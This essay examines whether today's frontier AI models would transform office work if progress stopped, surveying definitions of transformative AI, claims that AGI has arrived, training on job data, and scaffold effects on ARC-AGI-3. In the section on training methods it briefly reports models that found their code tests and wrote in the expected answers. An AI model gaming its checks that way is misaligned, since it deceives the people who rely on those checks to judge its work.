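# Whether current frontier AI models would already be transformative if fully integrated into work

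## What the claim says and how it could be tested

Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, general AI models have gone from answering questions to writing software, analysing documents and carrying out office tasks that take a person hours. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models. Some researchers and company leaders believe that existing frontier models could take over much of paid work, and that slow deployment is the main obstacle. Others believe that the models lack abilities that jobs require, so even years of deployment might not be enough.

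A thought experiment separates the two beliefs. It assumes halted progress, meaning that nobody ever trains a better model than today's, while everything else carries on. Engineers keep building products around the existing models, firms reorganise their work to suit them, and employees learn by trial and error what they can safely hand over. The question is what happens to work after five or ten years. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) disagreed with a confident answer he kept hearing, that the existing systems would still be "far more economically transformative than the internet". Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, is closer to that answer. gentic.news' *The AI Plateau* (2026) quoted him as saying that if development stopped now, AI would still transform a substantial portion of white-collar work over five to ten years.

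The answer depends on which models are being judged and what is assumed to stop when progress halts. Patel wrote in June 2025 about models such as Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus. Developers have released much stronger models since, so a sceptical verdict from 2025 does not automatically apply to the models of late 2026. Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, researchers at the AI company Anthropic, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in May 2025 to expect the automation of white-collar work within five years "even if AI progress totally stalls". But Douglas explained that today's training algorithms are good enough provided developers collect enough of the right data. That would mean further training on records of office work, which would produce a better model and so would not be possible if progress strictly halted.

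### From a model to a working system

A model by itself takes in text or images and returns an output, but doing a job takes much more. In an example Patel discusses, a small business owner tells an AI to do the firm's taxes. The AI has to search email, online orders and chat messages, write to people who owe an invoice, separate business expenses from private ones, ask the owner about doubtful cases and file the form.

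An agent is a model that works through many steps like this towards a goal, using software tools. The scaffold is the software around it that supplies the tools, the instructions and some kind of memory. Integration is the larger job of fitting the agent into an organisation, which means connecting it to the accounts, deciding what it may send without approval, and changing the bookkeeping so that an agent can follow it. Much of this work is dull. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, mentioned security permissions, legal review and old software that somebody has to rewrite.

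The context window is the text that a model can take into account at one time. This window holds what the agent learns about the business during a session. A scaffold can save notes for the next session, but the model itself doesn't change.

Diffusion means the spread of a technology through firms and households, including how intensively they use it. Intensity matters a lot here because a firm counts as a user even if its staff use AI for only a few tasks, and only some of the time. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic's research institute, draws on a census survey in which 18 percent of American firms used AI in late 2025. The paper assumes, however, that people were using AI on only about 10 percent of the occasions where it applied.

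Economists look for a technology's effects in two main statistics. Labour productivity is output per hour worked, which grew by 2.3 percent a year in the United States from 1947 to 2007, according to ITIF's *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025). Total factor productivity is output relative to all measured inputs combined, including machines and buildings as well as labour. A company that spends heavily on computers and then produces more with the same staff has raised its labour productivity, but its total factor productivity rises only if output has grown by more than the combined inputs. AI can raise labour productivity much more than total factor productivity because it runs on expensive data centres. In the most dramatic scenario that Korinek and colleagues model, American output in 2030 is 32 percent above its path without AI, but the country has also accumulated 56 percent more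 capital, and total factor productivity is only 13 percent higher.

### Three thresholds for "transformative"

People who argue about whether AI is transformative often have effects of very different sizes in mind.

The lowest of the three thresholds is an effect larger than the internet's. Agreement on this threshold is surprisingly broad, at least for AI in general. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect gradual change, and forecasters who expect superintelligence all agreed that AI would be at least as big a deal as the internet, though they found the idea hard to formalise. The threshold is also lower than it sounds, because a technology could match the internet without visibly changing the rate of economic growth. The writer Benjamin Todd points out in *Do we already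 have AGI?* that growth stayed at about 2 percent through the arrival of electricity, computers and the internet.

The middle threshold is the automation of most office employment, which is different from automating most office tasks. Patel thought that if AI progress halted, AI would take over many office tasks but less than 25 percent of white-collar employment. In his own work, the model could edit podcast transcripts, though not very well, and he still paid a person to do it.

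The most demanding definition of "transformative AI" is in Holden Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), written for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. It defines the term as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this leaves a lot to judgment, Karnofsky added a more detailed version with three alternative tests. An AI passes the first if it could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that drives such a transition. It passes the second if it can perform, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs worldwide in 2016 or earned over half of all wages. The third covers technologies such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, if they became the main driver of such a transition.

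The short definition concerns AI's effects on the world, while the jobs test concerns its capabilities, so a model could pass the jobs test even if nobody used it. Karnofsky noted that neither definition strictly implies the other. If firms have been slow to use capable models, two people could therefore agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether today's AI is transformative, because one applies the jobs test and the other the short definition.

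The comparison with the industrial revolution has also caused confusion. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), objected that it is far from obvious what would count as a "comparable" change. Luke Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, complained that most readers imagined something much too small, on the scale of the "fourth industrial revolution" discussed at business conferences.

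Other definitions use growth rates. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, said in the AXRP podcast interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021) that she counted software as transformative if it made the economy grow ten times faster. She based the factor of ten on the change in growth from roughly 0.1 percent a year before the industrial revolution to roughly 1 percent after it, as she explained in the Future of Life Institute's *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence*. Ten times today's 2 percent would be 20 percent. The economist Matt Clancy, quoted in AEI's *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction*, calculates that a decade at that rate would bring about 90 years of ordinary progress, enough to get from covered wagons to rockets. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) sets a higher threshold, using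 "explosive" only for years in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 30 percent.

Economists have also proposed a milder definition of transformative AI. In *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal want economists to prepare for such AI. According to Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they define it as AI that raises total factor productivity growth to at least three to five times its historical average.

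### One forecast, several verdicts

The scenarios of Korinek and colleagues show how much the choice matters. They feed assumptions about AI into a model of the American economy and calculate outcomes for 2030. They attach no probabilities to the results and let AI keep improving, so the scenarios don't forecast what would happen if AI progress stopped. In their "substantial" scenario, output ends up 8.3 percent above its path without AI, and they describe the technology as "more significant than the internet". Yet cognitive employment (management, professional, sales and office jobs) falls by 3.9 percent, which leaves nearly all office workers employed.

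| Test | Substantial scenario, 2030 | Extreme scenario, 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Larger effect than the internet | Passes, by the authors' description | Passes |
| AI automates most office employment | Fails: cognitive employment down 3.9% | Fails: down 21.5% |
| Total factor productivity grows 3 to 5 times faster | Fails: 2.3% a year, against 1.0% without AI | Passes: 7.3% |
| Economy grows 10 times faster | Fails: 5.4% a year, against 2% without AI | Fails: 15.4% |
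| Output grows over 30% in a year | Fails | Fails |

Even the extreme scenario falls short of Cotra's threshold, although the authors judge that its consequences would go well beyond those of any event in history. Most office workers are also still employed in this scenario, although AI by then affects roughly half of the tasks they did in 2025.

Although Patel is sceptical, his upper limit for the loss of white-collar employment if progress halted, just under 25 percent, is higher than the 21.5 percent in the extreme scenario. He gave no date and may well have expected a far smaller loss. But regardless of what they say about the internet, anyone who accepts a loss near that limit accepts that the lowest threshold would be met.

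### Able enough, and how soon in use

Discussions often conflate whether the models are good enough with how fast good-enough models spread. *The AI Labor Debate* (Teddy Tawil, 2026), a careful overview of the field for the Carnegie Endowment, treats gaps in capability and gaps in adoption separately when it sets out the case for slow change. But when it reduces the debate to two core disputes, it puts the pace of AI progress and the barriers to adoption into the same one.

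The two are easy to confuse because both predict that little happens in the short run. Korinek and colleagues describe AI's effects on the labour market so far as relatively muted, and note that this fits a world where the effects stay small just as well as one at the beginning of an upheaval. The distinction would remain even with better models. *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, summarises an economic model in which AI supplies "genius on demand", but the geniuses are at first underused because managers have built their workflows around problems that don't need genius.

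In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides the path from laboratory to economy into four stages: a new capability (language models), a product (an AI code editor), early adoption (individuals making simple apps) and adaptation, when people change what they do because the technology exists. If AI progress halted, the first stage would stop but the others would continue.

Korinek and colleagues calculate the share of work done with AI by multiplying the share of the economy's work that AI affects at all by the fraction of occasions on which people actually use it there. For mid-2026 they set the first at 14 percent and the second at 10 percent, which gives 1.4 percent of all work. If the first stayed the same and the second rose to 100 percent, AI would, by this rough estimate, have a part in 14 percent of all work. That is slightly more than the 12 percent in the substantial scenario,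 which combines better models with partial use.

This is arithmetic on their inputs, not their finding, and it deserves some suspicion. It assumes that people use AI on every possible occasion, while even the extreme scenario puts use at only 60 percent. The 14 percent is also a shaky measure of ability, because it comes from records of what people already do with Anthropic's model Claude. Those records leave out tasks that Claude could do well but that nobody has thought of giving it.

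Keeping the questions apart leaves room for at least four positions:

- Douglas and Bricken told the Dwarkesh Podcast that existing methods are enough and that the savings on salaries would make automation worthwhile within five years.
- Narayanan and Kapoor, whom Tawil quotes, expect transformative effects to take decades, because people and organisations adapt slowly however capable the models become.
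- Patel considers the models inadequate until they can learn on the job, and expects them to spread through the economy quickly once they can.
- Amodei, on the Dwarkesh Podcast, described two fast exponentials, one for what the models can do and a second, following behind, for their spread.

### What would count as evidence

Nobody can run the experiment itself, because developers keep releasing new models and firms keep switching to them. But the two explanations predict different things that people can observe. If the models are good enough and integration is the obstacle, a firm that stays with one model should keep getting more out of it for years, and the firms that have reorganised most thoroughly should be far ahead of the rest. If ability is the obstacle, firms that reorganise thoroughly should keep running into the same failures, and the gains should come in jumps when better models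 arrive. A more direct test is to give a model the files, tools and instructions that a real assignment requires and see whether a client would accept the result. A failure on this test would be hard to blame on managers being slow to integrate the model.

The future would still be hard to predict. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor call the social effects of AI three to five years out "anyone's guess", even if the only change is that current capabilities spread.

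The answer still matters a great deal for forecasts. If current models suffice, large effects require only time, money and reorganisation, and a stall in AI research would do little to prevent them. If the models fall short, the timing depends on when somebody develops the missing ability. Patel gave even odds that AI would be able to learn on the job as a person does by 2032. He also argued that computing power for training, which is growing more than fourfold a year, cannot keep growing at that rate beyond this decade, and that progress would then have to come mostly from better algorithms. If those prove hard to find, firms in the 2030s would be in a situation close to the thought experiment.

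## The essays that say AGI is already here, and their critics

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, AI that is as capable as people across most cognitive tasks. Between 2023 and 2026, a number of engineers, philosophers, investors and company leaders declared that it had arrived. Even if they are right, it doesn't necessarily follow that today's models could transform work, because they mean very different things by AGI, and the two most carefully argued essays explicitly reject economic results as a measure of intelligence.

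### General, with flaws

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford, made the case in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, published in 2023, when the leading models were early versions of ChatGPT and Google's Bard. They contrasted these models with older, narrow systems such as Deep Blue, which only played chess, and MYCIN, a 1970s program that only diagnosed bacterial infections and recommended treatments. The new models could write, translate, summarise and program, on any topic that people had written about online. Users could also describe a task the designers had never imagined, perhaps with a few examples, and the model would attempt it. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig gave this ability special weight because it means nobody has to list the tasks in advance.

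In "Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here," Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig preferred a scorecard with many dimensions to a single yes-or-no test of AGI. They still claimed that frontier models were competent at nearly any information task people can do, as long as it can be posed and answered in ordinary language and the result can be measured. Much paid work doesn't meet those conditions. When a purchasing manager decides whether to drop an unreliable supplier, some of the relevant knowledge comes from phone calls and past disputes, and nobody measures how good the decision was.

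Agüera y Arcas and Norvig acknowledged that the models of 2023 invented court cases, got simple sums wrong, and were "not fully qualified to be lawyers or doctors" even though they could pass the qualifying exams. Developers often tuned the training to the exact types of question in the exam, whereas a person who passes can usually do much more than answer such questions. Their view that AGI had arrived is consistent with their view that it couldn't do these jobs.

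They compared the models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine that historians now recognise as the first general-purpose electronic computer. The comparison is good, but it counts against quickly inferring economic effects from generality. ENIAC had a generality that its predecessors lacked, but it was slow, unreliable and hard to use. The large economic gains came from much better machines, and there would have been very little growth from computing if computer engineering had stopped in 1945.

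### By the standards people apply to each other

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature* in February 2026, is the most discussed version of the argument that AGI is already here. Its four authors are academics at the University of California San Diego who work across philosophy, machine learning and linguistics. They start from a common definition of AGI, quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*: "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". They accept that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but think it is enough to work with clear cases, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't.

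Chen and colleagues then make an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that would best account for the evidence. We conclude that other people are intelligent by listening to them and watching them solve problems, without looking inside their heads to check that they understand. Chen and colleagues hold that fairness requires using the same method for machines.

The essay sorts the evidence into three tiers, which Erika Johnson describes in the university's account of it. The lowest tier is literacy and adequate conversation. In a March 2025 experiment, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73 percent of the time, more often than they identified the actual humans as human. The expert tier includes gold medals at academic olympiads, doctoral-level problems in several fields and competent practical reasoning. The superhuman tier consists of revolutionary discoveries,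 which hardly anyone makes. According to the essay, frontier models had reached the first two tiers, and we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

The four then answer ten objections. Three of the answers matter for work, because each concerns something that employers pay for.

One objection is that the models lack agency. Chen and colleagues concede that the models don't form their own goals, and that even coding agents typically act only when a user sets them a task. But they argue that intelligence doesn't require autonomy, because the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that gives accurate answers only when asked, would still be intelligent. Will Conner, replying on Daily Nous, found this argument much too quick. He argued that some experts believe *general* intelligence includes forming new goals in new situations, and that these experts have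 no reason to grant that the oracle has general intelligence.

Even if the oracle counts as generally intelligent, it would leave part of an employee's job to other people. Somebody would still have to notice that a customer had stopped ordering, think of the right question, judge the answer and act on it. In many office jobs, noticing such problems is a large part of the work.

A second objection is that models hallucinate, meaning they state falsehoods confidently. The reply is that people also have false memories, cognitive biases and perceptual illusions, and we don't deny them general intelligence for it. That seems fair as a point about intelligence, but two workers with equal error rates are not necessarily equally useful. A commenter on Daily Nous pointed out that a philosophy professor can say roughly where their knowledge runs out, whereas a model's errors are hard to predict.

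In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus describe an experiment that supports the commenter. People and language models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions, and their final verdicts often matched. But when the evidence was thin or contradictory, the people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models kept giving confident verdicts even when the input flagged the uncertainty. The experiment dates from 2025, and newer models may do better. Such a difference greatly affects how much work someone has to check. If a bookkeeper gets five invoices in a hundred wrong but marks ten as doubtful, including those five, someone has to check ten invoices. If a model makes the same five errors and marks nothing, someone has to check all hundred.

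The third objection is that children learn a concept from a few examples, while language models need enormous amounts of data. Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who needed ten years to reach a given level plays just as well as one who needed a single year. That works for skills the model already has, but a job keeps requiring new learning. A new employee has to find out how the firm treats its customers and which of its spreadsheets are unreliable, and no large body of training data exists on such things. We can't tell from how well someone plays chess how quickly they would learn them. A model can pick up a good deal from the text in its context window, but Chen and colleagues don't address in their reply whether that is enough.

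None of this refutes the essay, because its conclusion is not about employment. Johnson reports that the four regard speed, efficiency and profitability as possible results of general intelligence, not as defining qualities. They also complain that industry leaders distort the question by demanding perfect reliability or instant learning, which we don't demand of individual people.

### Whether the right output proves intelligence

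Many of the philosophers who replied objected to inferring intelligence from behaviour. On Daily Nous, Tim Maudlin used an old counterexample, a look-up table so large that it contains a suitable reply to every possible typed input. Such a table would pass any written test, yet nobody would call it intelligent. He concedes that it might have to be larger than the visible universe, but says this doesn't matter to the conceptual point.

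Maudlin also has an argument about evidence, which I find—

that is, which a reader unmoved by the table may still find—persuasive. A shopper can usually tell real fruit at a glance, but not after learning that many people have been making convincing imitations. In the same way, knowing that engineers trained a system to produce human-like text should make us slower to infer intelligence from its answers. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had already rejected objections of this type. They call a criticism "prescriptive" if it demands that a system pass a test and also be built in a certain way, and they answer that anyone who finds the test insufficient should improve the test.

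*Nature* also published letters from critics. In *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) argued that intelligence is the only explanation anyone has for human cognitive behaviour, whereas engineers know that language models work by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). On this view, token prediction is enough to explain what the models do, so there is no need to add intelligence. But if neuroscientists one day explained completely how the brain produces behaviour, people would presumably still be intelligent. Token prediction also describes the task models are trained on and does not explain how a model solves a new problem. Leon Bergen, one of the four San Diego academics, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful".

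Quattrociocchi and colleagues expanded their *Nature* letter, *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* (2026), into the essay that describes the news experiment. They prefer an older definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments, and argue that high benchmark scores don't establish that ability. They also played down AI's mathematical results as recombinations of known techniques on sometimes obscure problems. That argument has weakened since September 2026, when OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution, generated by one of its models, to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Their complaint that models become unreliable when conditions differ slightly from the test is harder to dismiss.

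Objections about how AI models work hardly matter to the question of their effect on jobs. A look-up table that could do everything a tax accountant does would put the accountant out of work as surely as a thinking machine would. That effect does depend a great deal on how reliable a system is in unfamiliar conditions, whatever the system is called.

### Investors and executives

In January 2026, Pat Grady and Sonya Huang, partners at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, published *2026: This is AGI*, which gave the loosest definition of AGI and made the boldest claim about work. They defined AGI as "the ability to figure things out", which takes background knowledge, reasoning and the persistence to keep trying. They thought coding agents had recently supplied the persistence.

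Grady and Huang's main example is a founder who asks an agent to find someone to run developer relations. In 31 minutes, the agent searches job titles, finds them uninformative, turns to conference talks, checks which speakers have an active following and drafts an email to one candidate. The story illustrates the definition well, but it is not evidence about performance, because they don't say whether the candidate replied or whether a good recruiter would have chosen her.

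They also propose judging an agent by whether you can hire it, and they list products that already "function as" a law-firm associate, a recruiter or a medical specialist. Yet they estimate that agents could work reliably for only about 30 minutes. They expect agents to manage a full day's work by 2028 because the length of task that agents can handle has been doubling about every seven months. That forecast would not hold if models stopped improving. Grady and Huang disclose that they are investors, and a firm that funds AI companies gains if customers believe AGI is already here.

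The most prominent declarations came with OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes the company's president, Greg Brockman, as telling reporters "Welcome to the AGI era" while calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Under OpenAI's October 2025 terms with Microsoft, an expert panel would have had to verify a formal declaration of AGI, and some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on it (Scientific American, *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*). Brockman said that the term no longer had any contractual effect, and Siegler concluded that it had become a marketing term.

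Brockman's remarks about software are more relevant to work. In *OpenAI总裁*, Bu Shuqing (卜) summarizes in Chinese an interview Brockman gave to the analyst Ben Thompson. In Brockman's view, AI used to be unable to use a program unless someone had written a special connector for it, but Astra can operate nearly any program through the screen, as a person does. This would remove one of the more mundane obstacles to integration. Brockman added that companies still need guardrails, oversight and ways to track what the AI does.

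Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that month that "AGI has arrived". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither he nor Brockman named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. The society, which runs an academic conference on the subject, therefore compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over the decades, and stressed that the field has never agreed on one. Astra performed unevenly, scoring 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of a research mathematics benchmark but 72.6 percent on a test of computer use. Nobody had evaluated it on some of the proposed tests. The society also warned against crediting one model with another's achievements. A stronger internal model produced the proposed Navier–Stokes proof, and OpenAI used Astra only to formalise and verify it.

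Benjamin Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* uses a framework from Google DeepMind researchers that rates breadth and performance separately. A general system is "emerging" if it is about as good as an unskilled person, and "competent" if it matches at least the median skilled adult across most non-physical tasks. Higher levels require it to beat 90 percent of skilled adults, then 99 percent, then all of them. In 2023, the DeepMind researchers rated ChatGPT and Bard as "emerging AGI", and Agüera y Arcas and Norvig called such models simply AGI. The two verdicts are compatible, but an employer would care a great deal whether a system was emerging or competent.

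### From general intelligence to a job

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The arrival of AGI in this sense would settle the question of ability, but showing that it had arrived would take evidence from actual work. The evidence for AGI is much stronger on Chen and colleagues' definition, but meeting that definition implies nothing directly about jobs. People create confusion when they establish AGI by Chen and colleagues' definition and then draw conclusions that require the charter's.

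To get from general intelligence to replacing most office workers, one would have to add several premises:

- The model can do nearly all the tasks in a job, including those that nobody writes down.
- Its errors are rare enough, or its warnings good enough, that checking its work costs less than doing the work.
- It can keep a job going for weeks and notice what needs doing without a prompt.
- It can pick up what is peculiar to one employer.
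- It costs less than the employee, supervision included.

The unwritten part of a job can be decisive. In *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a Leiter Reports discussion of the *Nature* essay, one participant said that law professors had found language models deciding cases more like law students than like judges. The participant attributed this to the models learning from written opinions, since appellate judges often act on considerations they leave out of their opinions.

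Some who accept the AGI label treat these premises as a separate matter. *AGI is Here*, a February 2026 essay by a programmer, claims only a "minimum viable AGI" that can think, plan, pursue goals and meaningfully attempt most human tasks. Attempting a task is a lower bar than finishing it to a client's satisfaction. One commenter proposed a separate threshold, a remote worker who could replace a junior employee, and thought the models still missed it because they could not plan far enough ahead or keep learning. Another suspected that saved notes and groups of agents already allowed a crude form of learning, and that better scaffolds could take it further even if the models did not change. Their disagreement is about what would be possible if model progress halted, and it does not depend on whether current models count as AGI.

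Weak economic returns don't show that the models lack general intelligence, either. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years, along with a report that only a minority of firms see meaningful returns. They find both hard to reconcile with general intelligence. But firms that had barely integrated a very capable model would also report meagre returns, and Acemoglu's figure is a forecast, so it can't show what the models have failed to do. Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue in *AGI is not a milestone* that no capability threshold brings sudden economic effects, would expect a lag whether or not the models had general intelligence.

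The computer scientist Nils Nilsson suggested an employment test, one of the older proposals on the AGI Society's list. It measures progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can perform acceptably, rather than by measuring intelligence.

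## The case that models could automate most office work without further progress

If Douglas and Bricken of Anthropic are right, machines could come to pass Nilsson's test for most office jobs without any new research breakthrough. Their argument, which they made in Patel's *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?* in May 2025, has four steps:

1. Office work is so valuable that automating it would repay a very large investment.
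2. Companies can collect data on how people do it.
3. Existing training methods can turn such data into competence.
4. Therefore office work will be automatable, and largely automated, within about five years, even if research stalls.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *You Better Mechanize* quotes an announcement from Mechanize, a start-up that builds simulated workplaces for training AI agents, which estimates total pay at about $18 trillion a year in the United States and about $60 trillion worldwide. Those totals include nurses and builders as well as office staff, but even a small share of that money would pay for a lot of training data. A developer also has to train a skill only once, because every copy of the model then has it.

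The total is a poor guide to any particular task, though, because office work includes many tasks that are standard across firms and many that are specific to one. Suppose 50,000 people, each costing their employer $80,000 a year, spend 1 percent of their time on a standard insurance form. The form costs $40 million a year, so a $1 million project to automate it would pay for itself within two weeks. Now suppose five people at one firm spend a tenth of their time on a procedure that exists nowhere else. That procedure costs $40,000 a year, and the same project would take 25 years to pay off.

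Training data is harder to get for most office work than for programming. Programmers have put huge amounts of code online, and automatic tests show whether code works, but most office work has no similar public record or automatic test. Douglas imagined recording people's screens, at the extreme "every screen in America". A model would first learn to imitate the recorded work, then practise on goals with a clear result, such as whether a website stays up and people like it. But a recording of a claims handler would show that she approved a payment, not why she believed the customer. Feedback from users can also mislead. Douglas said that when Claude writes code for him, he sometimes rejects a suggestion that is 90 percent right and copies out the parts he wants. A system that learned from his clicks would count that suggestion as a failure.

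The training method Douglas had in mind is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a task many times, an automatic check scores each attempt, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. In May 2025 Douglas thought this had conclusively produced expert-level reliability only in competitive programming and mathematics. Models have since gone much further in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions in passing that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem. But a proof is either valid or not, and nobody has an equally clear way to check a letter to an angry client.

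Models can get around even good checks. Douglas described models that found the tests for their code and wrote in the expected answers. Long tasks cause a different problem, because the model gets only one score after a great deal of work. When Patel asked whether this would slow progress, Bricken replied that a competent model could practice just the hard parts, as people do. Douglas conceded that some feedback can't be hurried, such as when biologists wait for cells to grow. Feedback in an office can also be slow, and it can take a year to find out whether somebody hired the right person.

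The last step of the argument is the least developed. Douglas thought a "drop-in white collar worker" was very likely within two years and "almost overdetermined" within five, which would mean by mid-2030. Savings on salaries would give firms a reason to use one, but it is unclear how long they would take to reorganise. Patel also disputed the premise about ability, because he thought the models could not learn on the job as people do. Both guests work for a company that sells AI, and Douglas has invested in Mechanize. Patel has also invested in it, though he rejects the argument.

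### Whether training on job data counts as integration

In Douglas's scenario, developers keep training models on new data, so progress does not stop completely. Whether his claim applies to existing models depends on which kinds of training count as integration.

A bank that writes down its lending rules and puts them in an agent's context window is only integrating an existing model. A developer that collects recordings from thousands of firms and trains its next model on them has made a better model, since developers already improve models in much the same way. Fine-tuning, which means continuing to train an existing model on a narrower set of examples, is harder to classify. If the bank fine-tunes a model on its own past loans, it changes the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), but it seems fair to count that as integration because nobody outside the bank gets anything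 new. If a developer did the same for ten thousand tasks and put all those skills into one model, it would be odd to say that progress had stopped.

Bricken expected automation even if developers had to "hand spoon every single task to the model". A model that needs this can't yet do the tasks, so his argument supports the view that today's *methods* are sufficient but doesn't show that today's *models* are. That would require a different argument, that a model can do the work without further training if it has the right tools, instructions and notes. Douglas treated this as an open question. He said that developers had so far given models memory only as text, and that they might need to update the weights for each use.

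### Turning an existing model into a worker

A wholesaler, for example, might want an agent to process its suppliers' invoices. Firms seldom publish itemised costs for such projects, but the types of expense involved are fairly clear.

The first step is choosing which process to automate. According to OpenAI's launch announcement for its deployment business, engineers do this with managers and frontline staff. This takes up the time of the people who know the work best. Invoice processing is a good choice because there are thousands of invoices and suppliers complain about mistakes. A project is likely to disappoint if the task is rare or if nobody can tell a good result from a bad one.

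The firm then has to record how its clerks do the job. This mainly requires the clerks' time, and the record tends to leave out exceptions. The written procedure might be to match each invoice to an order, while every clerk knows that one supplier always bills for freight separately and that another needs a phone call.

Next, to give the agent practice, an engineer could build a copy of the accounting system, fill it with last year's invoices and compare the agent's decisions with the payments the clerks made. This is a software project with added computing costs. The firm could use the copy to fine-tune a model, or the engineer could use it to test which instructions work without changing the model. The main danger is that last year's payments include mistakes, and an agent that scores well will have learned to reproduce them.

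Connecting the agent to the real system involves the IT, legal and security departments. In *OpenAI launches a $4B Deployment Company*, maxrave infers from OpenAI's business page that the company sees governance, compliance, permissions and old software as the real bottlenecks. Models that operate programs through the screen need fewer custom connectors, but someone must still decide whether the agent may release a $50,000 payment.

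A firm has to pay for checking an agent's work for as long as it uses the agent. Bricken predicted that agents would produce work so easily that people's ability to verify it would become the bottleneck. A clerk who has approved 200 correct invoices in a row is also unlikely to look closely at the next one. The firm could check just a sample of the work, but then some errors will get through.

The largest savings probably require redesigning the process. The wholesaler could ask suppliers to send invoices in a standard format, pay small ones without review and move its clerks to disputed bills. That means retraining staff and persuading suppliers to change their habits, and either can fail even if the agent works perfectly. The redesign also may not reduce employment. Every, a media and software company, uses agents throughout its work. In its *Transcript: 'We Automated Everything With AI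 and Tripled Our Headcount'*, a staff member says there seems to be more human work than ever, and that the company has grown from four people to around 30 since the days of GPT-3. A successful young company would have been hiring anyway, so this isn't a good guide to what a large insurer would do.

### How much the scaffold alone can change

The clearest evidence that a frozen model can improve a lot comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple turn-based games without instructions, in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two scaffolds around the same model. In the standard scaffold, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The other preserves Astra's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so Astra can build on earlier work instead of reconstructing it.

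| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Scaffold that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for about $26,000 | 98.6% for about $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% for about $41,000 | 99.9% for about $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% for about $38,000 | 98.0% for about $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% for about $50,000 | 96.7% for about $23,000 |

The usual comparison is between the best score in each column, 62.7 and 99.9 percent. At the same "high" effort, the difference is larger, and the better scaffold costs less than half as much to run. An employer who had tried Astra with the standard scaffold could easily have concluded that the model couldn't do the job.

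Still, the scaffold accounts for only part of the rise in scores. *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, by ddxgz, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 percent in the spring of 2026. In July, OpenAI reported that retaining reasoning and condensing conversations had tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. If those settings had also tripled GPT-5.5's score, it would have reached about 1.3 percent. A scaffold helps a model use the ability it has, and GPT-5.5 seems to have had very little of the ability that ARC-AGI-3 tests.

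The games resemble jobs in one important way, since a new employee also has to work out how things are done in an unfamiliar place. With the better scaffold, Astra at maximum effort used fewer moves than the median human player on 96 percent of levels, so it was not succeeding by brute force. The human players were about 500 members of the public, whom ARC Prize did not select for skill at puzzles.

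In other ways the games are much easier than jobs. Their rules never change, every move gets an immediate response, and mistakes have no consequences outside the game. ARC Prize itself says that the test doesn't capture real-world complexity. The better scaffold solved the problem of remembering earlier events in a game, but an employee has to remember which emails from months ago still matter.

Astra's 99.9 percent result on ARC-AGI-3 cost $18,817. The run covered only some of the benchmark's 135 games, so it cost at least $139 per game, while human players received about $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses.

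### The capability overhang

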